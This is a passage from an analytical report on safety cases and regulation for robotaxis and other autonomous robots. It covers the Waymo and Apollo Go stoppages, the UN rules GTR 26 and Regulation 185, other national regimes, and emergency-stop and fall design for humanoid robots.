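Smith also says that a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3 instead of level 4. Waiting is safer than entering a junction for a single car that is unsure, as Waymo could reply, but this is less true when waiting cars block an ambulance.

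#### What Waymo changed

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's remedies addressed both operations and software. It added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a whole area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often. It also gave hotline staff more training and introduced a system for sorting urgent problems.

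Marking an area shortens the queue by removing some human checks. Waymo's safety case should therefore explain why those checks are unnecessary in a blackout, when pedestrians and other drivers may behave less predictably. The 7,000 crossings are useful evidence, but only those made without confirmation show how well the cars manage alone. The remedy also only addresses dark signals, so thick smoke or an earthquake could still cause a surge of requests for help with other problems.

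Waymo apologised at the March hearing but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic. It told the utilities commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that needed new rules. The city wanted emergency plans that grow with each company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. The city has the stronger argument, because Waymo cannot test on its own whether a fire crew can reach its hotline during a disaster.

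### Wuhan: a hundred stops at once

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in traffic in Wuhan. China then paused new robotaxi permits. Such a pause limits how many cars could stop together in future but does not make existing cars more reliable.

Independent breakdowns are very unlikely to stop so many cars at once. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, and each breaks down in traffic once every 1,000 hours and blocks the road for an hour. If the breakdowns are independent, an average of one car will be stuck at any moment. The chance of finding ten or more stuck at once is about one in nine million, and 100 would be practically impossible.

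Such a day is not visible in a yearly average, just as a day of unexpected snow is not. A backup can also fail if it shares a dependency with the system it backs up. Two computers in a car protect against a broken chip, but both can stop at once if they depend on the same server.

By then, companies had reason to expect this kind of event, because robotaxis had stopped in groups in San Francisco in 2023 and the blackout had happened only three months earlier. The right remedy depends on which shared part fails. If cars stop because they lose a connection, developers can design them to leave the road without it. If they stop because of a bad software update, a company can try each update on a few cars first.

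The delivery robots would block fewer roads in a failure like this than robotaxis, which spend most of their working day in roads. The robots spend 2 per cent of their time there, so if all 20 stopped at once, there would usually be no more than one in a road. But if two members of staff worked separately and each took ten minutes to recover a robot, it would take an hour and 40 minutes to clear the last ones from the pavement.

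The robot's existing fallback records describe one machine at a time. Its developers could add a record for the fleet:

| Shared dependency | What could stop many robots | Default response | Open doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile network | A power cut shuts down the masts. | Robots finish any crossing, then wait beside the ramp. | Nobody has tested 20 robots reconnecting together. |
| Remote operator | A cloudburst makes every robot ask for help. | The operator answers robots in roads first. | How many requests can one person handle safely? |
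| Kerb map | An update moves every kerb by 50 cm. | Two robots try each update for a day. | They may not visit the affected streets. |
| Detector software | A new version fails in low sun. | Five robots use it for a week before the rest. | The week may be cloudy. |

Trying an update on a few robots first limits how many stop if a problem appears early, though it does not prevent every shared failure. The main drawback is delay. When the update is an urgent safety repair, releasing it slowly leaves a known fault in the rest of the fleet for longer.

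### Construction zones: a repair that did not hold

Waymo's cars stopped too readily in the San Francisco blackout but kept going at construction zones. Robotaxis had struggled with closed roads for years. Koopman and Widen (2024) mention one that drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. When Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, its cars also had to handle closures on fast roads.

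In May 2026, incidents at freeway construction sites led to restrictions and corrective action, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. It recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June and then made more software changes. Freeway rides returned gradually from late July, according to *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026). On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame.

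In another incident, on Highway 280, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California's freeways, and it announced the ban six days later. The DMV cited "recurring incursions by [Waymo's] vehicles into active construction zones" despite the corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

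The order applied only to California, but Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere, affecting the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*). It was the second such pause of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo said the November incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. To return to California's freeways, it has to show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

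By November, Waymo knew about the condition, had tried to correct it and had put the cars back on freeways, so it was no longer an unknown unknown. The safety case for returning to freeways needed a claim that the correction worked, and the closure near Burlingame contradicted that claim.

A closed lane does not trigger a fallback if the car classifies it as open. Excluding closures from the operational design domain (ODD) has the same weakness as excluding flooded kerbs, because the car must still recognise the excluded condition. Road crews set up closures at night and move them as the work advances, so even a day-old map may be wrong.

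To tell whether a repair works, a company has to count the construction closures its cars meet and how many they enter. Suppose that before the repair, the cars entered one in 1,000 of the closures they met. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the repair had at least halved this rate, the company would need its cars to pass 6,000 closures without entering any. If the fleet met 400 a week, that would take 15 weeks, about as long as Waymo's freeway service lasted between late July and 5 November. A company could gather this evidence faster by staging closures on a test track and by using safety drivers on real freeways. Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

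Developers should use a safety performance indicator that divides the number of times the cars enter closed construction zones by the number of closures they meet. A rate per mile would hide the problem, because most freeway miles have no construction. Developers also have to find the closures that the cars failed to notice, for example by comparing the cars' routes with the highway agency's records. Otherwise the count would leave out the worst failures.

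The three cars near Burlingame should not count as three independent failures. They probably had very similar software and met the same cones and signs, so once one had gone in, the other two were much more likely to do the same. A company could reduce this risk by having the first car that meets an unexpected barrier, or a remote assistant who notices an entry, close that stretch to the rest of the fleet. The first car would still go in, but the workers would not face two more.

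### Crash rates and blocked ambulances

Waymo's strongest defence is its crash record. Sataua reports that Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with human drivers in similar conditions, they had 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused injuries, 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injuries or worse, and 93 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians.

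These are large differences, and if the comparison is fair, keeping Waymo off the roads would probably lead to more injuries. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that the software keeps changing, so earlier versions drove many of those miles. The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker, because 270 million miles is only about the minimum that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed even if the fleet had no deaths.

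The crash record also leaves out most of the harm in these cases. The 1,593 stops during the blackout do not count as crashes in themselves, even if a stopped car delayed an ambulance. The cars that entered construction zones put workers in danger but caused no collisions. Waymo's cars can therefore crash much less often than human drivers and still have unacceptable gaps.

Koopman and Widen argue that the usual definitions of safety encourage this omission. They propose new ones, which differ from those in ISO 26262 as follows:

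| Term | ISO 26262 | Koopman and Widen |
|---|---|---|
| Harm or loss | Physical injury or damage to people | Any adverse outcome, including damage to property or the environment and wider harm to society |
| Risk | How likely harm is, combined with its severity | How likely a loss or pattern of losses is, combined with its importance to the people affected |
| Acceptable safety | No unreasonable risk | The system meets every safety constraint |
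| Scope of the safety case | Functional safety, meaning protection against malfunctions | Safety throughout the system's life, with no limit to a stated environment |

A safety constraint is a limit that affected people or institutions place on a system. Low total risk would usually be one of several constraints. Another could require a robotaxi to pull out of the way of a fire engine with its siren on, even if the car's software calculates no risk of collision. A third could keep robotaxis off a street where another is already stuck.

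Koopman and Widen's approach would change how developers argue about trade-offs. If a robotaxi service halved total road deaths but doubled pedestrian deaths, it would count as an improvement in a safety case based only on total deaths, but a constraint on pedestrian deaths could rule it out. They concede that constraints may reduce a system's overall benefit, and possibly its overall safety. Someone who cares mainly about the number of lives saved can reasonably reject that trade-off, especially if the constraints delay a service that would prevent many injuries.

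The proposal is also difficult to apply because it is so broad. Koopman and Widen's list of safety problems includes robotaxis drawing passengers from buses and trains, which are safer than cars. A developer cannot predict this effect well enough to settle it in a safety case. The proposal is more useful when a city or regulator turns a concern into something people can check, such as a limit on how long a stopped car may block an emergency vehicle.

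Constraints can also conflict. "Do not move until somebody has checked for people" was a sensible rule after the Cruise accident, as was "do not block the road" after the blackout. But a delivery robot that hits a cyclist and stops in the path of a fire engine cannot follow both. Its developers should record which rule takes priority. They could have the robot stay still while anyone might be touching it and require an operator to look through its cameras within 30 seconds. They would then have to show that an operator can do so even when every other robot needs one too.

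## What regulators have required since 2026

On 24 June 2026, less than three months after the Wuhan stoppage, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations met in Geneva and approved the first worldwide rules for vehicles that drive themselves without supervision. It adopted the same requirements in two regulations because two treaties with different members govern vehicle rules. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement, whose 62 parties accept one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) comes under a 1998 agreement without that mutual recognition. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement and voted for GTR 26, according to CTV News.

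Neither vote immediately required manufacturers to do anything. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but the official notice to governments, from the United Nations (2026), gives a longer timetable for Regulation No. 185. Governments can object from 30 July 2026 until the end of January 2027, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) do so. This is unlikely, since more than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour.

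GTR 26 depends on national governments to adopt it. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 agreement starts its own process for adopting some or all of the text. A government that decides it cannot adopt the rules must tell the forum why.

### What a manufacturer has to document

The rules contain few numerical limits. In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on company processes, the safety case and reporting than on strict pass/fail tests. His remarks appear in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry in an online register that summarises UN papers on vehicle rules.

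The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the main duties in the draft of GTR 26. A manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of audited company processes that cover a vehicle from design to the end of its service. It must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show how credible its simulations are. It must also write a safety case, monitor its vehicles in service, and report safety problems to the authorities.

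The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022 and amended them as recently as March 2026. The original text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), lists the information a manufacturer must supply. The two sets of requirements compare as follows:

| Subject | UN rules | EU rules (2022 text) |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain (ODD) | Geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic | The ODD and its boundary conditions |
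| Leaving the ODD | The fallback and the possible end states | Design measures for conditions that exceed the ODD |
| Assumptions behind the tests | The credibility and limits of the simulations | The choice of scenarios, and the methods and tools |
| Residual risk | Arguments and evidence that it is below an "unreasonable" level | A statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks, with acceptance criteria |
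| Fallback | The manufacturer's defined response to a failure | The fallback strategy and the conditions for asking an operator to help |

A known unknown could go under several of these headings. If nobody has tested a car on wet cobbles, the manufacturer could exclude them from the ODD, include them and argue that the residual risk is acceptable, or leave them out of the safety case because it judges that the car is unlikely to encounter them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and developers of automated vehicles in the United States, complains that the draft requires manufacturers to address "reasonably foreseeable" situations without explaining how to quantify foreseeability or how many scenarios are enough. Cruise's staff thought the sequence of events behind their 2023 accident was far-fetched, so they might well have left it out of a safety case.

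The EU and UN rules also use different drivers as the benchmark for risk. Under the EU text, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of manually driven vehicles in comparable services and situations. The UN rules require a system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". If ordinary traffic causes ten injuries over a given distance, and sober, rested and attentive drivers cause six, an automated system that causes eight would meet the EU standard but not the UN one.

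There is no agreed figure for the careful driver, however. Draft guidance from July 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, asks manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply the concept, including any national differences. UL 4600 also lets the developer propose the level of safety, but under Regulation No. 185 a government authority can refuse the proposal.

### From "minimal" to "mitigated"

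The UN rules call the state at the end of a fallback a mitigated risk condition. The older term, minimal risk condition, implies a lower risk than its later definitions required. In January 2020, BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) defined it as a state in which the likelihood of a collision is at its minimum. By June, BSI had changed this to a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and the EU used much the same wording in 2022.

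"Mitigated risk" is a more accurate term than "minimal risk" for some stops. A car with failed cameras that stops in the fast lane of a motorway has reduced its risk compared with continuing to drive without them, but it has not minimised the risk if there was a clear hard shoulder beside it. The drafters made the change consistently, and GlobalAutoRegs lists an amendment to GTR 26 that replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

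It is still unsettled how much mitigation is enough under the new name. In late September 2026, three months after the vote, Britain submitted a paper that still listed the definition of the condition and the assessment of its risk among the open questions. Under draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. It could be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot.

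### Where the vehicle comes to rest

The same draft guidance says that the driving requirements specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Drafters had argued about this for months, and in April 2026 they considered saying nothing about end states. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they had not fully explored how the fallback should differ between systems that can hand over to a human and systems that cannot, and preferred to wait for the next phase of work. The draft for their July meeting included the shorter explanation given above.

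SAE submitted two papers in the same month. The first, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), corrected a suggestion that systems without a human fallback could meet a lower standard. SAE wrote that systems with and without a fallback must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules after leaving the ODD. In the second paper, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, SAE pointed out that a manufacturer does not have to report a vehicle that reaches the condition in an unsafe place, because the regulation does not define an unsafe place. The authorities may therefore never learn that the vehicle failed to reach a safe one. The manufacturer also does not have to report conflicts with other traffic while the vehicle is stopped.

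In July the drafters revised the guidance on reporting a failed fallback to include cases in which the system does not reach a safe state "in accordance with the manufacturers defined response" in the safety case. They also removed the provisions about the chosen stopping place and postponed deciding what to do when that place may have contributed to a collision before the vehicle moved again.

This gives manufacturers a reason to write vague records. Suppose two companies each have a car that stops in a motorway lane beside a clear shoulder:

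| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Response in the safety case | Stop on the shoulder if it is clear, otherwise in the lane. | Stop in the lane or on the shoulder. |
| What the car did | Stopped in the lane. | Stopped in the lane. |
| Departure from the record | Yes | No |
| Report of a failed fallback | Required | Probably not required |

Company A made the more useful promise but will look worse in the statistics. An approval authority could prevent this by refusing Company B's wording. The expected minimal risk condition, proposed in a 2022 commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, would help because it depends on the road and the rest of the vehicle, regardless of what the driving system was designed to do. Under that test, both cars should have reached the shoulder. Authorities could also draw on Flex 1888, a British guide in which BSI sorts manoeuvres and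 stopped conditions by risk.

Canada proposed another improvement on 28 September, which would replace "end states" with "possible vehicle resting positions" and require the system to select a condition as well as try to reach it. If the car also recorded that selection, an investigator could tell whether it had chosen to stop in its lane or had been heading for the shoulder when something else failed.

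The latest version of the guidance dates from 18 September, so it does not include Canada's proposal. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for adopting the guidance, about two months after Regulation No. 185 should take effect. The group responsible for the next phase is due to hold its first meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026. Its work list includes end states, remote assistance, connectivity and emergency vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2029 as the deadline for the group's final drafts.

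The rules are more specific about what a vehicle does after a collision. The draft of GTR 26 required the vehicle to remain stationary "unless directed by a road safety agent". A rule like this would have prohibited the Cruise car from pulling over with a pedestrian underneath. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that police or paramedics may take a long time to arrive in some parts of the United States. That concern is reasonable after a minor collision on a busy bridge, but the draft could address it by letting the vehicle move once a remote operator confirms that nobody is near the wheels.

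### What the authorities hear after launch

In the draft of GTR 26, the thresholds for reporting an occurrence included an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. The Alliance considers both too broad, because buying a bandage at a pharmacy might count as medical attention and a minor sensor fault might mean a car has to be towed. But neither threshold would cover a car that delays an ambulance without crashing, as one did during San Francisco's blackout.

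Under a proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a manufacturer would report departures from the remote intervention described in its safety case. If a company had promised that assistants would answer within 30 seconds, long queues for assistance during a blackout would be a clear departure. If it had written only that "remote assistance is available", an authority would find a departure much harder to show. Britain has suggested going further, with possible new requirements for how a vehicle should behave when expected remote support does not arrive.

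The European Commission has also tested safety performance indicators that might give earlier warning. In driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving. This means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 times in 100. The time left before a collision scored 0.832, and guessing would score 0.5.

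Those results help detect close following, but a robotaxi waiting at a dark traffic light with an empty road ahead would look safe on both measures. A regulator worried about stoppages would need other indicators, such as how many minutes stopped vehicles block a lane and the largest number of vehicles stopped at once.

### The same ideas in different legal systems

Under the 1958 agreement, a government authority must examine a type of vehicle and approve it before anyone can sell it. Other countries then accept this type approval. When Switzerland asked whether every authority would need the expertise that Regulation No. 185 requires, Britain replied that only the authority granting the approval would. Mutual recognition saves dozens of countries from repeating the same review, but a manufacturer could take a weak safety case to the least demanding authority, and the others would have to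 accept the result.

The EU rules apply to three uses: vehicles that work within a predefined area, vehicles that travel between fixed points, and automated parking. Once a vehicle has stopped, an operator on board or at a remote site can request that it move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, with the automated system still driving. At that speed, a car 30 m from a lay-by would take 18 s to reach it, which is long enough to surprise other drivers. The manufacturer therefore has to consider the risk of this move as well as the risk of the stop.

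China's mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, takes effect in July 2027. At a UN meeting in January 2026, the Chinese representative said China's rules build on the draft GTR 26 "with additional and more detailed provisions", according to GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers that sell in both China and Europe may therefore be able to reuse the structure of a safety case but will probably have to add evidence for China.

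Britain separates approval of the vehicle from permission for it to drive itself. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each authorised vehicle must have an Authorised Self-Driving Entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer. The UK government's *Call for Evidence Developing AV Regulatory Framework* makes this entity responsible for meeting safety requirements throughout the vehicle's working life. The Act also makes it a crime for the entity to give the government false safety information and, in some circumstances, to withhold safety information. An engineer could cite this offence to a manager who wants vaguer wording than "standing water can hide the kerb". The government has yet to complete the detailed regulations and plans for the Act to take full effect in the second half of 2027.

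The United States has no federal requirement for a safety case, but NHTSA has for years encouraged companies to publish assessments of their own safety. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal safety standards have to be objective enough for them to do so. Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own regulations.

In July 2026 NHTSA began asking for comments on new voluntary guidance, and the comment period runs until July 2027. Possible chapters include the safety case, remote assistance, work zones, emergency responders and behaviour after a crash. These topics largely match the problems Cruise and Waymo have had. NHTSA does require companies to report crashes, and in 2026 it sought to renew that requirement for three years with less paperwork.

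The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's powers and aim to replace differing state rules with a federal framework. California meanwhile revised its own regulations. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department added the term "end user" for a person who owns or leases an automated vehicle but did not make it. Private ownership complicates a safety case because a robotaxi company can order its whole fleet off the road during a storm, while a private owner might ignore a message to do the same.

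California can also issue and restrict permits, a power that a federal guidance document does not provide. The DMV used it in November to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

### Robots that are not road vehicles

Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, so it does not cover the pavement delivery robot. If the robot's developers sold it in the EU, they would probably have to follow the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which is due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027.

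The Machinery Regulation requires a risk assessment and a technical file, but not a safety case that argues from claims to evidence. One advantage for the people who work with the machine is that the instructions must warn them about the remaining risks. The delivery robot's dispatchers would therefore have to receive the warning about heavy rain with the robot. Under Regulation No. 185, similar information could stay in a file that only the manufacturer and the authority read.

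The regulation also covers mobile machines that work without constant human control. A supervisor should be able to stop such a machine remotely or move it to a safe position, but only when they can see the area around it, directly or through cameras. The delivery robot's remote operator would therefore need a view all around the robot.

The regulation requires an outside assessor for safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A kerb detector that kept learning from each delivery would clearly qualify if the robot relied on it for safety. A detector that the developers trained once and then froze is harder to classify, although it could miss a flooded kerb just as easily.

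### Who writes the record and who reads it

The systems differ most in who can see the result:

| System | Who writes the record | Who reads it | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | The manufacturer | An independent reviewer and the authority that grants approval | Not normally |
| EU 2022/1426 | The manufacturer | The approval authority or its technical service | Not normally |
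| Britain's 2024 Act | The company seeking authorisation | Government assessors | Depends on detailed rules still in preparation |
| US voluntary assessments | Any company that chooses to | Anyone | Yes |
| US crash reports | The company | NHTSA | Partly, with some details removed |
| California permits | The company | The DMV | Partly, with trade secrets removed |
| EU Machinery Regulation | The manufacturer | National authorities on request, and an outside assessor for some machines | The technical file is not, but users receive the warnings about remaining risks |

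The most detailed records are generally the least public. A voluntary assessment is easy to find, but a company can leave embarrassing information out of it. A safety case under Regulation No. 185 should include that information, but a fire chief would have no automatic right to read the safety case.

If the United States adopts any of the UN rules, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants everyone who reviews a safety case to be bound by a confidentiality agreement, and it wants internal safety analyses protected from use as admissions in court. It accepts redacted public versions "where appropriate". Protection in court could make engineers more candid, but it would also make it harder for an injured cyclist to prove that a company knew about a danger and did nothing.

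### Flexible safety cases or fixed tests

The UN rules rely on safety cases partly because automated vehicles differ so much. A campus shuttle travelling at 20 km/h and a lorry crossing a continent need different evidence. A fixed set of tests would be too easy for one and irrelevant to much of what the other does. New designs would also have to wait for new tests.

A more basic difficulty with fixed tests is that nobody yet knows how to write a complete set. NHTSA has conceded that the data, methods and metrics for such performance standards "do not yet exist", in a passage that the Alliance itself quotes. Manufacturers can also design for a known test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and control pollution properly only during it. Even without cheating, engineers who knew that a test for automated vehicles used orange cones on a straight road would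 naturally spend more time on orange cones and straight roads.

Short tests are also poor at detecting rare failures. Suppose an authority stages ten construction closures on a track, and a car passes if it enters none of them. A car that enters one closure in five would fail the test about nine times in ten. A car that enters one in 1,000 would pass 99 per cent of the time, although a large fleet of such cars could drive into a closure every few weeks.

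The argument for fixed tests starts with weaknesses of human judgement, such as fatigue, that do not affect the result of a braking test. The Alliance argues that manufacturers cannot aim at a standard they cannot measure, and that two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same simulation. The draft does not say when a manufacturer has tested enough, how long a review may take or how to appeal. The Alliance also doubts that any jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the rules envisage. The Nimrod case shows that this objection is serious.

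The Alliance also supports GTR 26 as a first step and considers the safety case a useful tool. It opposes review before launch in the United States and suggests that authorities could audit a manufacturer's test results instead of running their own tests. If regulators accepted all of these positions, they would rely heavily on action after launch, when the people at risk are already sharing the road with the vehicles.

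Some of the disagreement comes from the word "performance-based", which both sides like but use differently. AAMVA (2026), an association of state vehicle administrators, praises the draft of GTR 26 for being performance-based instead of prescriptive, meaning it does not dictate a design. The Alliance uses the term for requirements with measurable results. A rule that vehicles must drive as well as a careful human is performance-based in AAMVA's sense but not yet in the Alliance's.

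Fixed tests work best for narrow tasks where most people agree on the right result. An authority could check whether a car stops within its lane when a main computer fails, and whether it moves aside for a siren. It could also require the company to answer its emergency hotline within a minute while half the fleet needs help. The authority could run that test without knowing anything about the car's software, and it would probably have exposed the problem behind San Francisco's 53-minute phone call.

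For everything else, a safety case is the better basis, provided someone outside the company tests a few of its claims. GTR 26 lets each country run confirmatory tests. Without warning the manufacturer, an authority could test an unexpected claim, such as that the vehicle will stop on the shoulder in heavy rain, using a water tanker to wet the track. Because the manufacturer could not prepare for one particular test, it would have to make sure all its claims were true. The authority would need engineers who can read a long safety case and find the claim most likely to be false, and such engineers are scarce. Mutual recognition would let a few well-staffed authorities do this work for dozens of countries, if manufacturers could not avoid them by applying to a more lenient authority.

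## Walking robots that fall when power is cut

A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stand, so it falls when its motors lose power. The usual emergency stop for factory robots, which cuts power to the motors, can therefore create a new danger. A wheeled delivery robot that loses power may stop in a bad place, but it stays upright.

### What the red button does on a factory robot

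Safety standards for electrical machinery sort stops into three categories. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* gives the definitions from the American standard NFPA 79, and Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2* matches each category to a safety function in the motor drive:

| Category | What the machine does | Drive function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors at once. | Safe torque off |
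| 1 | Brakes under control, then cuts power. | Safe stop 1 |
| 2 | Brakes under control and keeps the power on. | Safe stop 2 |

ABB's *Typical safety functions* explains that with safe torque off, the drive stops supplying the motor, which then coasts to a stop without braking. Factory arms usually have separate brakes that clamp the joints when power is cut.

An ABB robot manual, *Robot stopping functions*, lists category 0 and category 1 as the options for an emergency stop. The same options apply to a protective stop, which a sensor can trigger when it detects a person. The manual follows the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. The current edition, ISO (2025), covers robots in workplaces that the public cannot enter. It treats the robot as an incomplete machine because someone still has to add tools and guards for a particular job.

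ISO 10218 also sets a reliability level for the functions that control the highest risks, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE. These functions typically have to reach "performance level d", which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. The report points out that the specialised robot standards implicitly assume that the robot has a fixed or stable base. An arm bolted to the floor is normally safe once its joints are braked and its power is off.

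### The energy in a fall

The average humanoid in Prather and Keller's survey of current models is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. If a slightly heavier robot of 70 kg falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases:

energy = mass × gravity × drop = 70 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 550 J

The falling humanoid hits the ground with about 550 J of energy, the same as a 7 kg bowling ball dropped from 8 m. A 40 kg delivery robot rolling at 1.5 m/s has 45 J. If the humanoid topples stiffly, like a uniform pole 1.63 m long, its head hits the floor at about √(3 × 9.81 × 1.63) = 6.9 m/s, or 25 km/h.

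Locking the joints does not rule out a fall. Prather and Keller advise designers to assume that a locked pose is unstable, because a robot frozen in mid-stride can topple. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* adds that the fall could be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. For example, if a worker presses the stop button because the robot's hand has caught their sleeve, a category 0 stop could bring the robot down on them.

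The emergency stop on Rainbow Robotics' four-legged RBQ puts every joint into "High Damping", in which the legs resist movement but accept no commands. The robot may then sink to the ground, according to the company's *Emergency Stop and Recovery Procedures*. Its *Emergency stop procedures* tell users to allow up to about 1 m for a safety-related stop on flat ground, and more on slopes. A low robot with a foot near each corner will usually sink roughly straight down, but a two-legged robot with the same damping would probably tip over.

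### Kneeling, standing, falling or keeping clear

Developers of a two-legged robot have four main candidates for a safe state. Each depends on different parts of the robot, and some situations rule it out:

| Response | Sensors it needs | Power and computing it needs | When it is unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneel or sit, then switch off | Tilt, joint positions, foot contact and a view of the floor | Leg motors and balance software for a few seconds | On stairs, with a failed leg motor, with a load that blocks the knees, or with a person in contact |
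| Step into a stable stance and stay powered | The same, including a view of where the foot will land | Leg motors and balance software for as long as the robot stands | On stairs without room for both feet, with a load too heavy to balance, with a nearly empty battery or with faulty balance software |
| Fall slowly, away from people | Tilt, joint positions and the location of everyone nearby | Damping in the joints, plus motors and software to steer the fall | On stairs, with a dangerous load, with people on several sides or with a person in contact |
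| Keep people out of the fall zone | Scanners that cover the whole zone, or a locked fence | Power and computing for the scanners, which can be separate from the robot's | In public places, on stairs with people below, with a load that could roll out of the zone, or in work that requires contact |

Kneeling is a category 1 stop, because the robot moves under control before it cuts the power. The legs have to be fail-operational for the few seconds this takes. Supplying the energy is fairly easy. A robot that draws 1 kW for 3 s uses 3,000 J, less than a tenth of what a phone battery holds, so a small backup battery could cover a broken connection to the main one. Backing up the balance software is harder, because a second computer running the same program may produce the same error.

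Developers also have to decide what happens if the robot fails to kneel. On a factory arm, a timer can cut the power after three seconds whether or not the arm has finished braking. If a humanoid is still upright when the timer runs out, cutting the power will make it fall. If the power stays on, the robot can still move after somebody has pressed the emergency stop.

Standing still is a category 2 stop. In an example from Prather and Keller, a robot puts both feet on the ground when a person approaches and stops stepping. It also chooses a pose from which it would fall away from that person if it lost power. This is sensible with one person nearby, but such a pose may not exist with a worker on each side.

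The same example sets the radius of the zone around the robot equal to the robot's height, then adjusts the shape for the robot's speed. People have to be outside the zone, or the robot motionless, before anything goes wrong. Suppose the robot needs 0.2 s to detect a person and 1 s to plant both feet, and travels 0.5 m in that time. If the person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, the robot has to start stopping when they are this far away:

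distance = 1.63 + 1.6 × 1.2 + 0.5 ≈ 4 m

In a warehouse with aisles 3 m wide, the robot would keep stopping for people in the next aisle. Even 4 m may not be enough if the robot is holding a crate above its head. Prather and Keller present their zone as an illustration and do not recommend it as a rule.

All four responses are difficult on stairs. The robot has no room to kneel, and if it falls, the danger zone extends to the bottom of the flight. The developers could exclude stairs from the operational design domain or let the robot climb only when the staircase is closed to people.

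A robot in physical contact with a person has even fewer choices. If it is helping an elderly person out of bed, kneeling could pull them down and a fall could crush them. It would have to stay standing and keep supporting the person until someone else took over. The safety case would then depend on the robot's ability to stay balanced through a fault, because it would have no safer state to enter. Prather and Keller note that this kind of task is beyond the current standard for robots that work in contact with people.

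### Teaching a robot to fall

A robot can lose its balance before it has time to kneel or step. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained two models for the Unitree G1, a humanoid that weighs about 35 kg. The first predicts unavoidable falls from the robot's tilt, rotation and joint movements. It was trained on simulated walks disrupted with pushes, slips, trips, delays and faulty sensor readings. The second takes control during the fall.

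Developers can adjust how early the predictor raises the alarm, but earlier warnings bring more false alarms:

| Setting | Stable moments wrongly classed as falling | Average warning before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Late | 0.04% | 0.29 s |
| Middle | 0.06% | 0.41 s |
| Early | 0.16% | 0.70 s |

A false alarm is serious because it makes the robot throw itself to the floor. The predictor checks for a fall 50 times a second, or 180,000 times an hour, so a false alarm on 0.06 per cent of checks would mean 108 an hour. Ordinary walking should produce far fewer, because the simulated walks were deliberately disrupted and all ended in a fall. The real robot had no false alarms when the researchers pushed it gently. A safety case would still need the number of false alarms per hour of normal work.

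The warning is also too short for people to move out of the way. A person walking at 1.5 m/s covers about 60 cm in 0.41 s, and most people would barely have begun to react. The prediction can trigger a better fall, but the area must already be clear.

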